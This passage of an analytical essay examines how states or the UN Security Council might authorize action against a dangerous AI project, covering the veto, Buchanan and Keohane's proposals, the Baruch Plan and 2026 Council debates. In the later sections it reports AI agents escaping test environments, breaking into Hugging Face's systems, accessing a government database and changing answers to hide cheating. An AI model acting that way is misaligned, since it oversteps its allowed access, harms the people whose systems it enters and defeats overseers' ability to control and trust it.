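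Criticism of the veto has continued. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, world leaders promised to intensify efforts to agree on its future, including possible limits on its scope and use (Security Council Report, 2026). Polls reveal little about whether the public shares this dissatisfaction, because they usually ask about the UN as a whole, and respondents may be thinking of refugee camps or vaccines. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that opinions of the UN had improved over the previous year in Nigeria, Germany, Canada, the United States and Australia but worsened in Kenya and Israel. Vision of Humanity's *Is public trust in the UN falling*, which also draws on polling by Edelman, describes a clear recent decline in trust after decades of slow erosion.

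A state's view of the Council also depends on its relationship with it. Binder and Heupel found that Council members criticized it less than other states did, while states facing coercive measures under Chapter VII were significantly more critical. Membership may also improve the public's view at home. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse found tentative evidence that Indian newspapers covered the UN more favourably while India held an elected seat in 2011 and 2012.

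The experiments leave out the people in those states. Most respondents were citizens of countries that might attack, or of their allies. They were asked whether they favoured an attack, not whether the target had a duty to comply or its friends had a duty not to interfere. If the Council authorized strikes on the project, neither approval in Tokyo or Washington nor anger among the host's citizens would settle whether it had the right to do so. The host's citizens might well be angry even if the strikes were justified, since people rarely welcome an attack on their own country.

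## Authorization without a veto: proposed alternatives to the Council

If Russia vetoes a resolution against the dangerous project, governments that want to stop it could seek approval from the General Assembly, a group of democracies, or a new body that the permanent members do not control. That approval would have to change what states may lawfully or rightly do. The states giving it would also need a better claim to decide than the five permanent members have, or the privilege would only pass to other states.

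### The General Assembly and Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly has no permanent seats and no veto. In November 1950 it adopted a procedure, known as Uniting for Peace, for when the Council is deadlocked. The Soviet Union had boycotted the Council until August of that year, and in its absence the other members had supported the defence of South Korea. Once the Soviet delegate returned and could veto further measures, the United States turned to the Assembly.

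Under the Uniting for Peace procedure, if a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly can take up the matter immediately and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members can call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto the call because it is procedural. A majority of UN members can also request a session. In 1956 the Council used the procedure over the objections of Britain and France, which had vetoed resolutions on the attack on Egypt. In February 2022 it did so again over Russia's objection, and within days the Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

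The Assembly can only recommend measures. Under Article 11 of the Charter, it must refer any question that requires "action" to the Council, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice read "action" to mean coercive enforcement. The Assembly was able to send peacekeepers to Egypt in 1956 because Egypt agreed. It could recommend an export ban against the project's host, as it recommended an arms embargo on China and North Korea in 1951. But states are free to impose such bans anyway, and a recommendation, unlike a Council order, would not override a trade treaty.

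The 1950 resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The project would be at most a threat to the peace, so the Assembly could not recommend bombing it even under the resolution.

The procedure removes the permanent members' privilege more completely than any other arrangement now in use, but the rule that replaces it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India. The Assembly also depends on governments that may vote for a cause without making any sacrifice for it. The 2022 resolution did not ask for sanctions, and most of the 141 states that supported it never imposed any on Russia.

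### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for preventive force

After the invasion of Iraq, Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane asked how states might authorize force against dangers that are still distant. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane 2004) defines force as preventive if it anticipates harm that is neither under way nor imminent, which would describe an attack on the project. Banta (2018) explains in *Grasping neither war nor peace* that Buchanan and Keohane consider the present system too strict, because one permanent member can block a justified attack for bad reasons, and too lax, because nobody penalizes the governments that propose or approve an unjustified one.

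Their scheme would hold both sides accountable. If a neighbour wanted to bomb the project, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The neighbour signs a contract with a diverse group of states, accepting the rules of the scheme in advance.
2. It presents its evidence to the Council, and governments that oppose the attack put their reasons on record.
3. If the Council approves, the neighbour attacks. An impartial commission then investigates whether the danger was real and the force proportionate.
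4. If the commission finds against the neighbour, the neighbour pays a penalty, such as compensation. If it finds in the neighbour's favour, states that opposed the attack may have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace.
5. If the Council refuses, the neighbour can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which holds its own hearings and reviews the results.

A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit the money beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. A permanent member that had attacked might also veto the commission's findings. To prevent this, the Council would agree in advance to treat votes on the commission's membership, report and penalties as procedural. But the great powers declared at San Francisco that they could veto a decision on whether a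 question is procedural, so all five would have to accept this arrangement before they knew which of them it would hurt.

The deposit would discourage bluffing. Suppose the neighbour puts down $10 billion and loses it if the commission finds that the project was harmless. The neighbour's expected loss is $1 billion if it is 90 percent sure of its evidence, but $8 billion if it is only 20 percent sure. A fixed deposit would favour rich countries, however, because a small country could hardly risk as much as a government that spends trillions of dollars a year.

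Buchanan and Keohane expect strong states to accept these constraints because they need allies. They point out that other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the Council had authorized, while the United States was paying over 80 percent of the cost of the 2003 war, which the Council had not authorized. The comparison gives their view some support, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait may explain much of the difference.

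The commission would have a harder task with the AI project than with Iraq, where inspectors could check whether weapons existed. It would have to judge from the ruins of the laboratories what an unfinished system would have done. Buchanan and Keohane would also have the commission ask whether the attacker's case had been reasonable. This test protects attackers who made an honest mistake, but it makes penalties harder to impose, since most governments could find an expert who had agreed with them.

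Under the proposed scheme, a coalition of democracies can approve what the Council has refused, so the veto remains but matters less. Critics whom Banta discusses object that this gives the coalition's members special rights to govern others. Some also doubt that any commission could bind a powerful state unless the commission itself had something close to sovereign power.

### Lee's moral critique

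In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, the philosopher Steven Lee (2005) argues that anyone who defends preventive force must explain how a state can be liable to attack, meaning that it has lost its usual moral protection, when others only expect it to commit aggression. Lee finds no such explanation in Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, and he thinks no procedure can repair this, its main fault. Careful hearings might improve forecasts of a state's conduct, but even an accurate forecast does not show that the state has already done anything to lose its protection.

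In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee compares this with criminal law. Courts can punish people for conspiracy or attempt before any harm occurs, but only if they have taken a step to carry out their intention. Similarly, a state that has begun an attack is liable to force before its missiles land, while a state that may attack one day is not.

Lee also argues that preventive attacks make war more common, because other states cite them as precedents or use them as pretexts. Requiring an international body's permission might reduce this effect. But a rule that allows some first strikes is less clear than a ban on striking first, because it depends on judgments that are controversial and easily biased. Lee adds that the proposed review body is not a court, so the possibility that it might become one gives a state no legal justification for attacking now.

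Buchanan and Keohane replied in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005) that an appropriate process could make preventive force justifiable. According to Banta, they argued that accountability would help keep such wars proportionate despite the considerable risks of toppling a regime. This argument is a better answer to the worry about consequences than to the charge about liability. Buchanan addressed liability more directly in 2007, arguing that a state can be a legitimate target if it is "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on others, even if the harm is still distant.

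Buchanan's answer suits a reckless project better than Lee's criminal comparison does. A host that may lose control of its AI system is not preparing an attack, so it has taken no first step towards one. But it may already be endangering its neighbours, as a driver who speeds past a school endangers people before hitting anyone. If the risk is grave and the host has no good reason to impose it, its claim to be left alone is weaker.

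Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, argues that even "pinpoint" attacks almost always kill civilians, so the deaths of people near the laboratories are more certain than the harm the attack is supposed to prevent. Lister also doubts that several governments will judge the danger better than one, because a state considering war may not share all its intelligence. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme therefore depends on sharing the evidence, which is the part an attacking state has most reason to resist.

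### A concert of democracies

Other writers wanted democracies to decide routinely on the use of force. Daalder and Kagan (2007), in *America and the Use of Force*, proposed a worldwide "Concert of Democracies" to make these decisions in cases other than self-defence. Until it existed, NATO members would decide, preferably joined by countries such as Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The United States would consult its partners, and they would supply capable forces and be willing to use them.

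Daalder and Kagan argue that sovereignty includes a duty to prevent dangers that could spread abroad, such as unsecured nuclear material or deadly pathogens. They say Russia and China treat a country's internal affairs as its government's own business, so the Council will usually fail to act early, when force may cost least. Critics ask how a few states can decide for nearly two hundred. Daalder and Kagan reply that it matters which governments support an action as well as how many. In their view, an intervention can be legitimate only if elected representatives decide on it.

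But the citizens of the host country did not elect the representatives of the concert's members. Voters in Germany can authorize their parliament to send German soldiers abroad, but they cannot give it a right over another country that they do not have themselves. The host accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN, however limited its choice, but it never accepted the concert's, so "self-appointed" describes the concert better than it does the Council.

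The best reply is that the concert would be open to any country that became a democracy, whereas the Charter names the Council's five permanent members. This is an improvement, but the existing members would decide who qualified. Strict standards could also leave the concert without the means to act. Lister notes that excluding states with recent records of serious human rights violations, as Buchanan suggests, would rule out nearly every state able to use preventive force, including the United States.

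Daalder and Kagan would also let the United States use force over the objections of "some, many, or even most" of its partners. The concert could then approve an American attack but not forbid one. Its members would often disagree, as democracies did over Iraq in 2003 and the strikes on Iran in 2026.

By the time they published *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane had themselves become sceptical of a democratic coalition. They warn that its members might pursue their own interests in the name of human rights, and that elected leaders answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners whom an intervention would harm. They expect China and Russia to see the coalition as a hostile alliance, which could damage cooperation on trade and climate change. They also note that a draft treaty for one such concert forbade its members to use force against each other. The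 concert therefore could not use force against a dangerous project in a member country, much as a permanent member can veto Council action against its own project.

### Consent given in advance

Buchanan and Keohane still do not think that states must always wait for the Council. They consider it a legitimate institution, despite its secrecy and its failures, because peacekeeping and other work have brought real benefits. But they deny that it has exclusive legitimacy, which would make it wrong for anyone else to decide on intervention without its permission. Their argument concerns humanitarian crises:

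1. The Council has repeatedly failed to authorize justified interventions against genocide and similar crimes, and its claim to sole authority hinders others from stepping in.
2. It has little prospect of improving, because the permanent members will not give up the veto.
3. If an institution keeps failing at one of its main tasks, obstructs others and is unlikely to improve, people may try to build a better one, provided that they have a reasonable chance of success and the risks are acceptably low.
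4. At least one better institution is feasible.
5. Therefore the Council does not have exclusive legitimacy over these decisions, and people may try to create an alternative.

The conclusion allows states to build a better institution, but not to bomb the project as soon as a permanent member casts a veto. The first premise is also hard to extend from massacres to dangerous technology. The Council's inaction in Rwanda left hundreds of thousands of people to die, but its refusal to authorize the invasion of Iraq looks better in hindsight, because Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

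To support the fourth premise, Buchanan and Keohane propose "precommitment regimes". An elected government would sign a contract with democracies of its choice, authorizing them to intervene on its territory if, for example, soldiers overthrew it. The government could cancel the contract at any time, but the leaders of a coup could not. The Council could also cancel it by nine votes, with no veto. Buchanan and Keohane think the idea would be most useful in Africa, where, between 1960 and 2005, an attempted coup followed at least a fifth of constitutional changes of leadership within four years.

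This proposal goes further than the others towards removing privilege. The state that may face intervention chooses who can intervene, and no permanent member can block the contract or prevent its cancellation alone. The privilege could return in two ways. Cancelling a contract does not look like a procedural matter, so a permanent member could insist on its veto. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that other states might refuse to recognize a new country or admit it to a trade agreement until it signed. The new country's consent would then be little freer than the smaller states' consent was in 1945.

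A similar contract could allow named countries to disable any AI project that passed an agreed limit or shut out inspectors, but the right to cancel would defeat its purpose. Coup leaders have no right to cancel a contract, whereas the lawful government may be running the AI project itself and could cancel the day before the named countries attacked it. A one-year notice period would make the contract harder to escape, but it would also expose the country to force that its current government, and perhaps its voters, no longer accepted. Lawyers dispute whether consent given earlier by treaty can make such force lawful.

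### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the great powers had a chance to create a system for controlling atomic energy without a veto. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every dangerous atomic plant, control supplies of uranium and thorium, and license and inspect other atomic work. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

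Much of this came from an earlier American document, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Baruch's two major changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The new old arms control*, were to make punishment automatic and to prevent any permanent member from vetoing it. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed the offences that a treaty should punish, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous atomic project without a licence.

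Baruch gave two reasons for excluding the veto. First, a state that had promised not to build atomic weapons should not be able to protect itself, or a friend, from the consequences of breaking that promise. Second, there would be little time to respond, since a country that seized a plant might produce a bomb within twelve months. The first reason is stronger. A vote takes no longer when members can veto the result, so the main danger was that a veto would stop the Council from acting at all.

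The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, with the veto still applying to any system of control. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the American plan in July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account that favours the Soviet side, stresses that the new system would decide by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. This concern was reasonable, because Poland was the Soviet Union's only dependable ally among the commission's twelve members.

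The United States also meant to keep its bombs until the safeguards worked. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. During the transition, other states would have had to open their mines and plants to the Authority while one state still had atomic weapons. The Soviet plan had the opposite fault of disarming the United States first and then letting the Soviet Union veto any punishment if it built a bomb itself.

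Neither side gave way. In October, Baruch said that the United States would refuse any atomic agreement that included a veto (Ashburton Guardian, *United States' Stand*, 1946). The commission's report accordingly called for a treaty under which no veto could protect a wilful violator (Columbia Journalism School, *1946*). A cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) lists Gromyko's main objections to the report: it did not place the control system within the Security Council, its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step.

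On 30 December, after 82 meetings, the commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Time reported that the next two stages would require unanimity. All the permanent members would therefore have had to agree to give up the veto, which the Soviet Union had just declined to do.

Gromyko's point about the Charter was weaker legally than politically. The five permanent members could promise in a treaty not to veto punishment for atomic violations, and this would not require amending Article 27. But if one of them broke the promise, its negative vote would probably still defeat a Council resolution. The commission never worked out exactly how the Authority and the Council would fit together, so it was unclear who would punish a great power, and with what forces.

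Claude compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because it stops Council action before a conflict among the great powers can escalate into war. Punishing the Soviet Union by force would have meant a world war, whatever the voting rule. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier report, regarded international control mainly as a warning device. Such a warning does not require anyone to give up a veto, and it would give other governments time to respond if inspectors discovered that a country was building bombs.

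The Baruch Plan may have failed for reasons other than the dispute over the veto. The American Department of Energy's *International Control* emphasizes the Soviet Union's unwillingness to give up its veto. But Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they had already decided to build a bomb, they would not have accepted the plan under any voting rule.

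If all the great powers had accepted the plan, each of them, including the United States, would have lost a legal privilege, and a majority that the United States could expect to lead would have gained power. ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, presents the plan in *Cold War to Code War* as a missed alternative to decades of nuclear risk. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) instead concludes that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a single powerful monopoly. The history supports the second reading, because states later accepted the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

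In November 1948 the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the Assembly had no power to make the Soviet Union join. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviets had exploded an atomic device.

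## Threat to the peace: from nuclear programmes to AI projects

The Baruch Plan would have made it an international offence to run an unlicensed atomic project. After the plan failed, the Security Council gradually acquired a similar power without a new treaty, by treating weapons programmes as threats to the peace before anyone had used the weapons. It later applied the term "threat to the peace" to a disease. The Council would have to extend the term again, to an AI system that has not yet harmed anyone, before it could order the host state to shut down its project.

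### Weapons as a threat in themselves

When the Council imposed its arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, it found that the country's acquisition of arms was a threat to the peace, given its government's policies and acts. The finding concerned one government with a record of attacking its neighbours. On 31 January 1992, Council members met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government and agreed on a statement that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security, whichever country acquires them. They added that instability with economic, social, humanitarian or ecological causes had become a threat too.

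Inspectors had recently uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. The discovery gave governments a reason not to rely on treaties alone.

The 1992 statement created no obligations. The Council's president issues such statements when all fifteen members agree on the text, and governments generally do not regard them as binding. The statement also described the danger as the spread of weapons, which left out the arsenals the permanent members already had. The Council could similarly treat the spread of advanced AI systems to new countries as the threat and exempt the countries that built them first.

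In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The Council repeated the 1992 wording in a unanimous resolution and called on both countries to stop their weapons programmes, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. Both kept their weapons. The Council can therefore call something a threat without being willing to act on it.

### North Korea

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When it tested several missiles in July 2006, Japan wanted a resolution under Chapter VII, but China objected, and the Council condemned the tests without mentioning the chapter. On 9 October North Korea exploded a nuclear device. Five days later the Council unanimously found "a clear threat to international peace and security". It demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons and stop testing ballistic missiles. It also banned all states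 from selling the country heavy weapons, luxury goods and equipment for its nuclear and missile programmes.

The Council's action against North Korea is the closest precedent for an order against an AI project. North Korea had not attacked anyone with its nuclear weapons. It said it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to have them, and no general treaty forbids missile tests. The Council could likewise act against an AI project even though no treaty limits such projects.

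But the Council imposed sanctions only after an explosion that seismic stations around the world had recorded. China, North Korea's main trading partner, had resisted sanctions three months earlier. The public and unmistakable explosion seems to have changed China's position more than the underlying danger did, since governments had known about that danger for years.

North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by September 2017. The Council responded by banning its exports of coal and textiles and capping its oil imports, but North Korea kept its weapons. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions.

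### Resolution 1540 and the charge of legislating

Unlike the North Korean measures, resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004, set rules for every country. A few months earlier, governments had exposed a private network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for the network. The existing treaties mainly restrained states, so a group or company could exploit any country with weak laws.

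In resolution 1540 the Council decided that all states must:

- refuse any support to non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help others do so;
- keep track of dangerous materials, protect them, and control their export.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority. It also created a committee to review governments' reports on the steps they had taken.

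India, then not a Council member, objected that the Council was taking on legislative functions and that this could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Fifteen governments had made rules that all the others had no chance to refuse. Pakistan, an elected member, complained that the Council was unrepresentative and that five of its members had nuclear weapons themselves.

The sponsors answered that the danger was urgent and that a treaty might take years, during which a terrorist group could buy a weapon. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", which does not limit the Council to one country or crisis. The sponsors also made concessions. They held an open debate where states outside the Council could comment, let governments choose the details of their own laws, and stated that the resolution did not alter existing treaties. China got the sponsors to remove a reference to intercepting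 ships, and Britain assured other states that the resolution did not authorize force.

Urgency is a good reason to act before a treaty exists, but a weaker reason to keep the rules permanently. The duties in resolution 1540 have no expiry date, though the committee's mandate does, and the Council has extended it to 2032. The Council has also imposed rules on all states repeatedly. It did so against terrorist financing in 2001, before resolution 1540. In 2014 it required all states to make travelling abroad for terrorism a crime, and in 2017 it required them to collect data on airline passengers.

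Resolution 1540 already applies to part of the danger from AI. If a company knowingly used an AI system to help a terrorist group develop a biological weapon, its government would be required to treat this as a crime, because the resolution covers such help by any means. The resolution would not cover a company that lost control of a system by accident, or a government that ran the project itself.

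### Ebola, and dangers without an enemy

On 18 September 2014 the Council unanimously found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. About 130 states sponsored the resolution, a record at the time. Nobody had caused the outbreak deliberately. The Council reasoned that the disease could undo the recovery of countries recently at war, such as Liberia and Sierra Leone, and lead to unrest.

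An AI accident could fit the same reasoning. If a system that nobody intended as a weapon shut down hospitals and banks in several countries, the Council could point to the resulting disorder without having to prove that anyone meant harm. But in the Ebola resolution, the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. It urged governments to send doctors and equipment and called on them to lift travel restrictions against the affected countries. The governments of the three worst-hit countries wanted the help, whereas a state hosting an AI project would be resisting an order. The resolution therefore supports finding that an AI accident threatens the peace, but it is a poor precedent for enforcing an order against the host.

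Council members have not always agreed that such dangers are the Council's business. In 2020 they argued for more than three months before adopting a resolution on COVID-19, and then said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace. In December 2021 twelve members voted for a draft on the security risks of climate change, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, arguing that the subject belonged in the UN's climate negotiations.

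### Whether an AI project could qualify

The Council could almost certainly find, as a matter of law, that an AI project threatens the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat. The appeals judges in the Tadić case held that the Council's discretion has limits, but a finding about a project that might cause deaths abroad would fall well within them. It is harder to say what the Council would need to know for its finding to deserve belief. The Charter sets no standard of proof, so nine members could make the finding on weak evidence, provided no permanent member vetoed it, and it would have the same legal force as a unanimous finding based on strong evidence.

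*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "underdeveloped". It notes that the Council was designed to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct and has no regular access to technical expertise on AI. The Council's existing bodies would also struggle to establish who was responsible.

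**Evidence.** A nuclear test can be detected because it shakes the ground, but no comparable signal reveals what an AI system can do. A data centre's electricity use indicates the size of a project, but not whether its system obeys instructions. The Council would have to rely on the developer's own tests, on intelligence, on inspectors or on incidents.

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident that May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached outside systems during similar tests. According to *From the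 General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

These incidents are strong evidence that advanced agents can act against instructions and attack real systems, but weaker evidence of a threat to international peace. Hugging Face is an American company, so that attack did not obviously set one state against another. The Australian case did cross a border into a government's system, but reading health statistics hardly endangers peace. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, examined the Hugging Face attack. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the panel's report as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

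A slight risk across the whole industry may justify general safety rules, but it does not show which project to stop. Suppose that one project in twenty is dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the safe ones. A flagged project would then have only about a one in three chance of being dangerous. That could be enough to order an inspection, which would produce better evidence, but it would be a poor basis for bombing. The figures are invented, but any imperfect test of a rare danger has the same problem.

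The Council does not have to wait until an attack is imminent, as a state acting in self-defence does. Resolution 1540 responded to the risk that terrorists might one day buy weapons of mass destruction. The Council could therefore act against the project years before it is completed.

Waiting would be more dangerous with AI than it was with North Korea if the first unmistakable demonstration of a system's power were itself a disaster. Early incidents might give warning, though, as the one in July did. Acting early is also risky, because the Council would know less about the finished system and might stop something harmless. Temporary measures under Article 40 fit best. The Council could ask for a pause and access for inspectors, and reserve sanctions for a refusal or worse evidence.

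The Council can find a threat to the peace without blaming anyone, as it did in the Ebola resolution, but it must still decide whom to address. An attack by AI agents might pass through rented computers in six countries, and investigators might not learn for months which company had built the agents or whether someone had stolen them. Even if they identified the company, the law of state responsibility does not normally treat a company's acts as its government's unless the government directed or controlled them. The Council can avoid this second problem by ordering the government to control what happens on its territory, as it did in resolution 1540, but it would still need to know which territory was involved.

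OpenAI confirmed its part in the July attack, so attribution was unusually easy. But the best-documented incidents involve American companies, and the United States could veto any finding about them. The Council is more likely to reach a finding about a project in a country that has no veto and discloses less, but the evidence there would probably be weaker.

### The Council's discussions of AI, 2023 to mid-2026

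The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records that Secretary-General António Guterres warned there about hate speech and disinformation. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists an informal meeting on similar subjects in December 2023 and a second formal meeting, convened by the United States, in December 2024. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* reports that Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told the Council that AI could threaten international peace and security.

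South Korea's president chaired an open Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks. On 31 December, four of the Council's fifteen members issued a joint statement that recalled its primary responsibility for peace and promised to follow the implications of AI for it. The signatories were Slovenia, Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member among them. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that the statement took no position on governing AI, because states disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

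In some discussions, the Council treated AI as a tool for its existing work, such as peacekeeping, and in others as a weapon for someone to use. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington, members discussed how terrorists use AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes negotiations over a planned presidential statement as tense, partly because of its wording on new technology. None of this required the Council to decide whether building an AI system could itself endanger peace.

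### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France, the Council's president that month, put this subject on the agenda. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Council's first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, spoke first. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying "The dangers are real and imminent." According to Stanciuc, he said that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He called for licensing of the most advanced AI, a common definition of AI incidents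 and a shared way to report them.

Bengio used "imminent" to describe a class of technology rather than a coming attack, so his statement would not support a claim of self-defence, but it could help support a finding under Article 39.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe and under control. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing threat information.

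Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could be a risk to humanity if people managed it poorly. He proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and notification of serious incidents. Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbid much of what the biological weapons ban would cover. Verification would be the more significant addition, since neither provides international inspectors.

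Altman and Amodei know more about their systems than most governments do, but they also have commercial interests. Rules that their companies can afford to follow might burden smaller competitors. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned the Council instead about the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries. He wanted more open-source tools and mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do. Such records would be useful evidence for the Council whatever the motives of the companies that supplied them.

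The permanent members' positions, as reported by Xinhua and the other accounts of the meeting, were far apart:

| Permanent member | Position on the risks | Where it wants decisions made |
|---|---|---|
| China | Countries should improve regulation and emergency response, and people must keep the final decision in military uses | Mainly at the UN, in a widely agreed global framework |
| France | Capabilities should not grow faster than the ability to assess and control them | At the UN, with a global mechanism for governing AI |
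| Russia | Human control is the main safeguard | In each state, with international talks by consensus in specialized forums |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure safety and make companies transparent | Through a single set of global standards, with the G20 as the starting point |
| United States | The risks are no reason to pause development | Not in any new structure of global governance |

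France made the most direct case for the Council's involvement, arguing that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that could be used for peaceful or harmful ends. This argument links AI to dangers that the Council already addresses. It supports a finding that misuse of AI threatens the peace more easily than a finding that loss of control does, because loss of control could occur without a terrorist or a weapon.

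The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he called "superintelligence". Borenstein reports that Trump accepted that the technology brings challenges but compared warnings of disaster to exaggerated predictions about global warming. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the objection in the Council. The contrast with Blinken's speech less than two years earlier shows how far a permanent member's position can move after an election.

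Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to entrench their lead in AI. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports that he also objected to the small number of African, Asian and Latin American members. Repkin said states should decide for themselves how to keep AI under human control, and that a group of government experts in Geneva was the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. He cited a report the group had agreed on by consensus that month as proof that the group worked.

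China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a larger role for the UN but did not single out the Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes his warning against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forces countries to take sides. According to Xinhua, Fu also promoted a new intergovernmental organization for AI cooperation based in Shanghai. He insisted that every country may choose its own AI technology, which would be hard to reconcile with an embargo on the host's equipment.

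None of these positions rules out a finding against a single project. The United States objects to worldwide governance, which an order against one country would not create. Russia and China voted for sanctions on North Korea and Iran while defending national sovereignty in general. A worldwide licensing rule modelled on resolution 1540 looks much less likely, because the United States has rejected global control and Russia wants each state to set its own controls.

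The United States and China were meanwhile dealing with each other directly. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary had spoken of a possible mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation described the outcome as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Such a deal could warn each government of an accident earlier, but it would give the other 191 UN members no say.

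### The November debate and Britain's turn to the G20

An informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November 2026. Six days later Latvia's president chaired an open debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change, as Valsts prezidenta kanceleja's *TIEŠRAIDE* (2026) announced. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told members that they had a special duty to keep competition over new technology from destabilizing peace. He asked for common baselines for advanced AI, independent oversight and shared methods of verifying risks. But he pointed to the scientific panel and a global dialogue on governing AI as the places to build this cooperation, and both belong to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

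The week before, about 100 countries had failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, Global Issues reports. This weakens Repkin's argument that the specialized forums are working. Although experts there could agree on a report, governments could not agree to negotiate rules. Consensus lets any participant block a decision, so moving a subject from the Council to such a forum gives every state the blocking power that only five have now.

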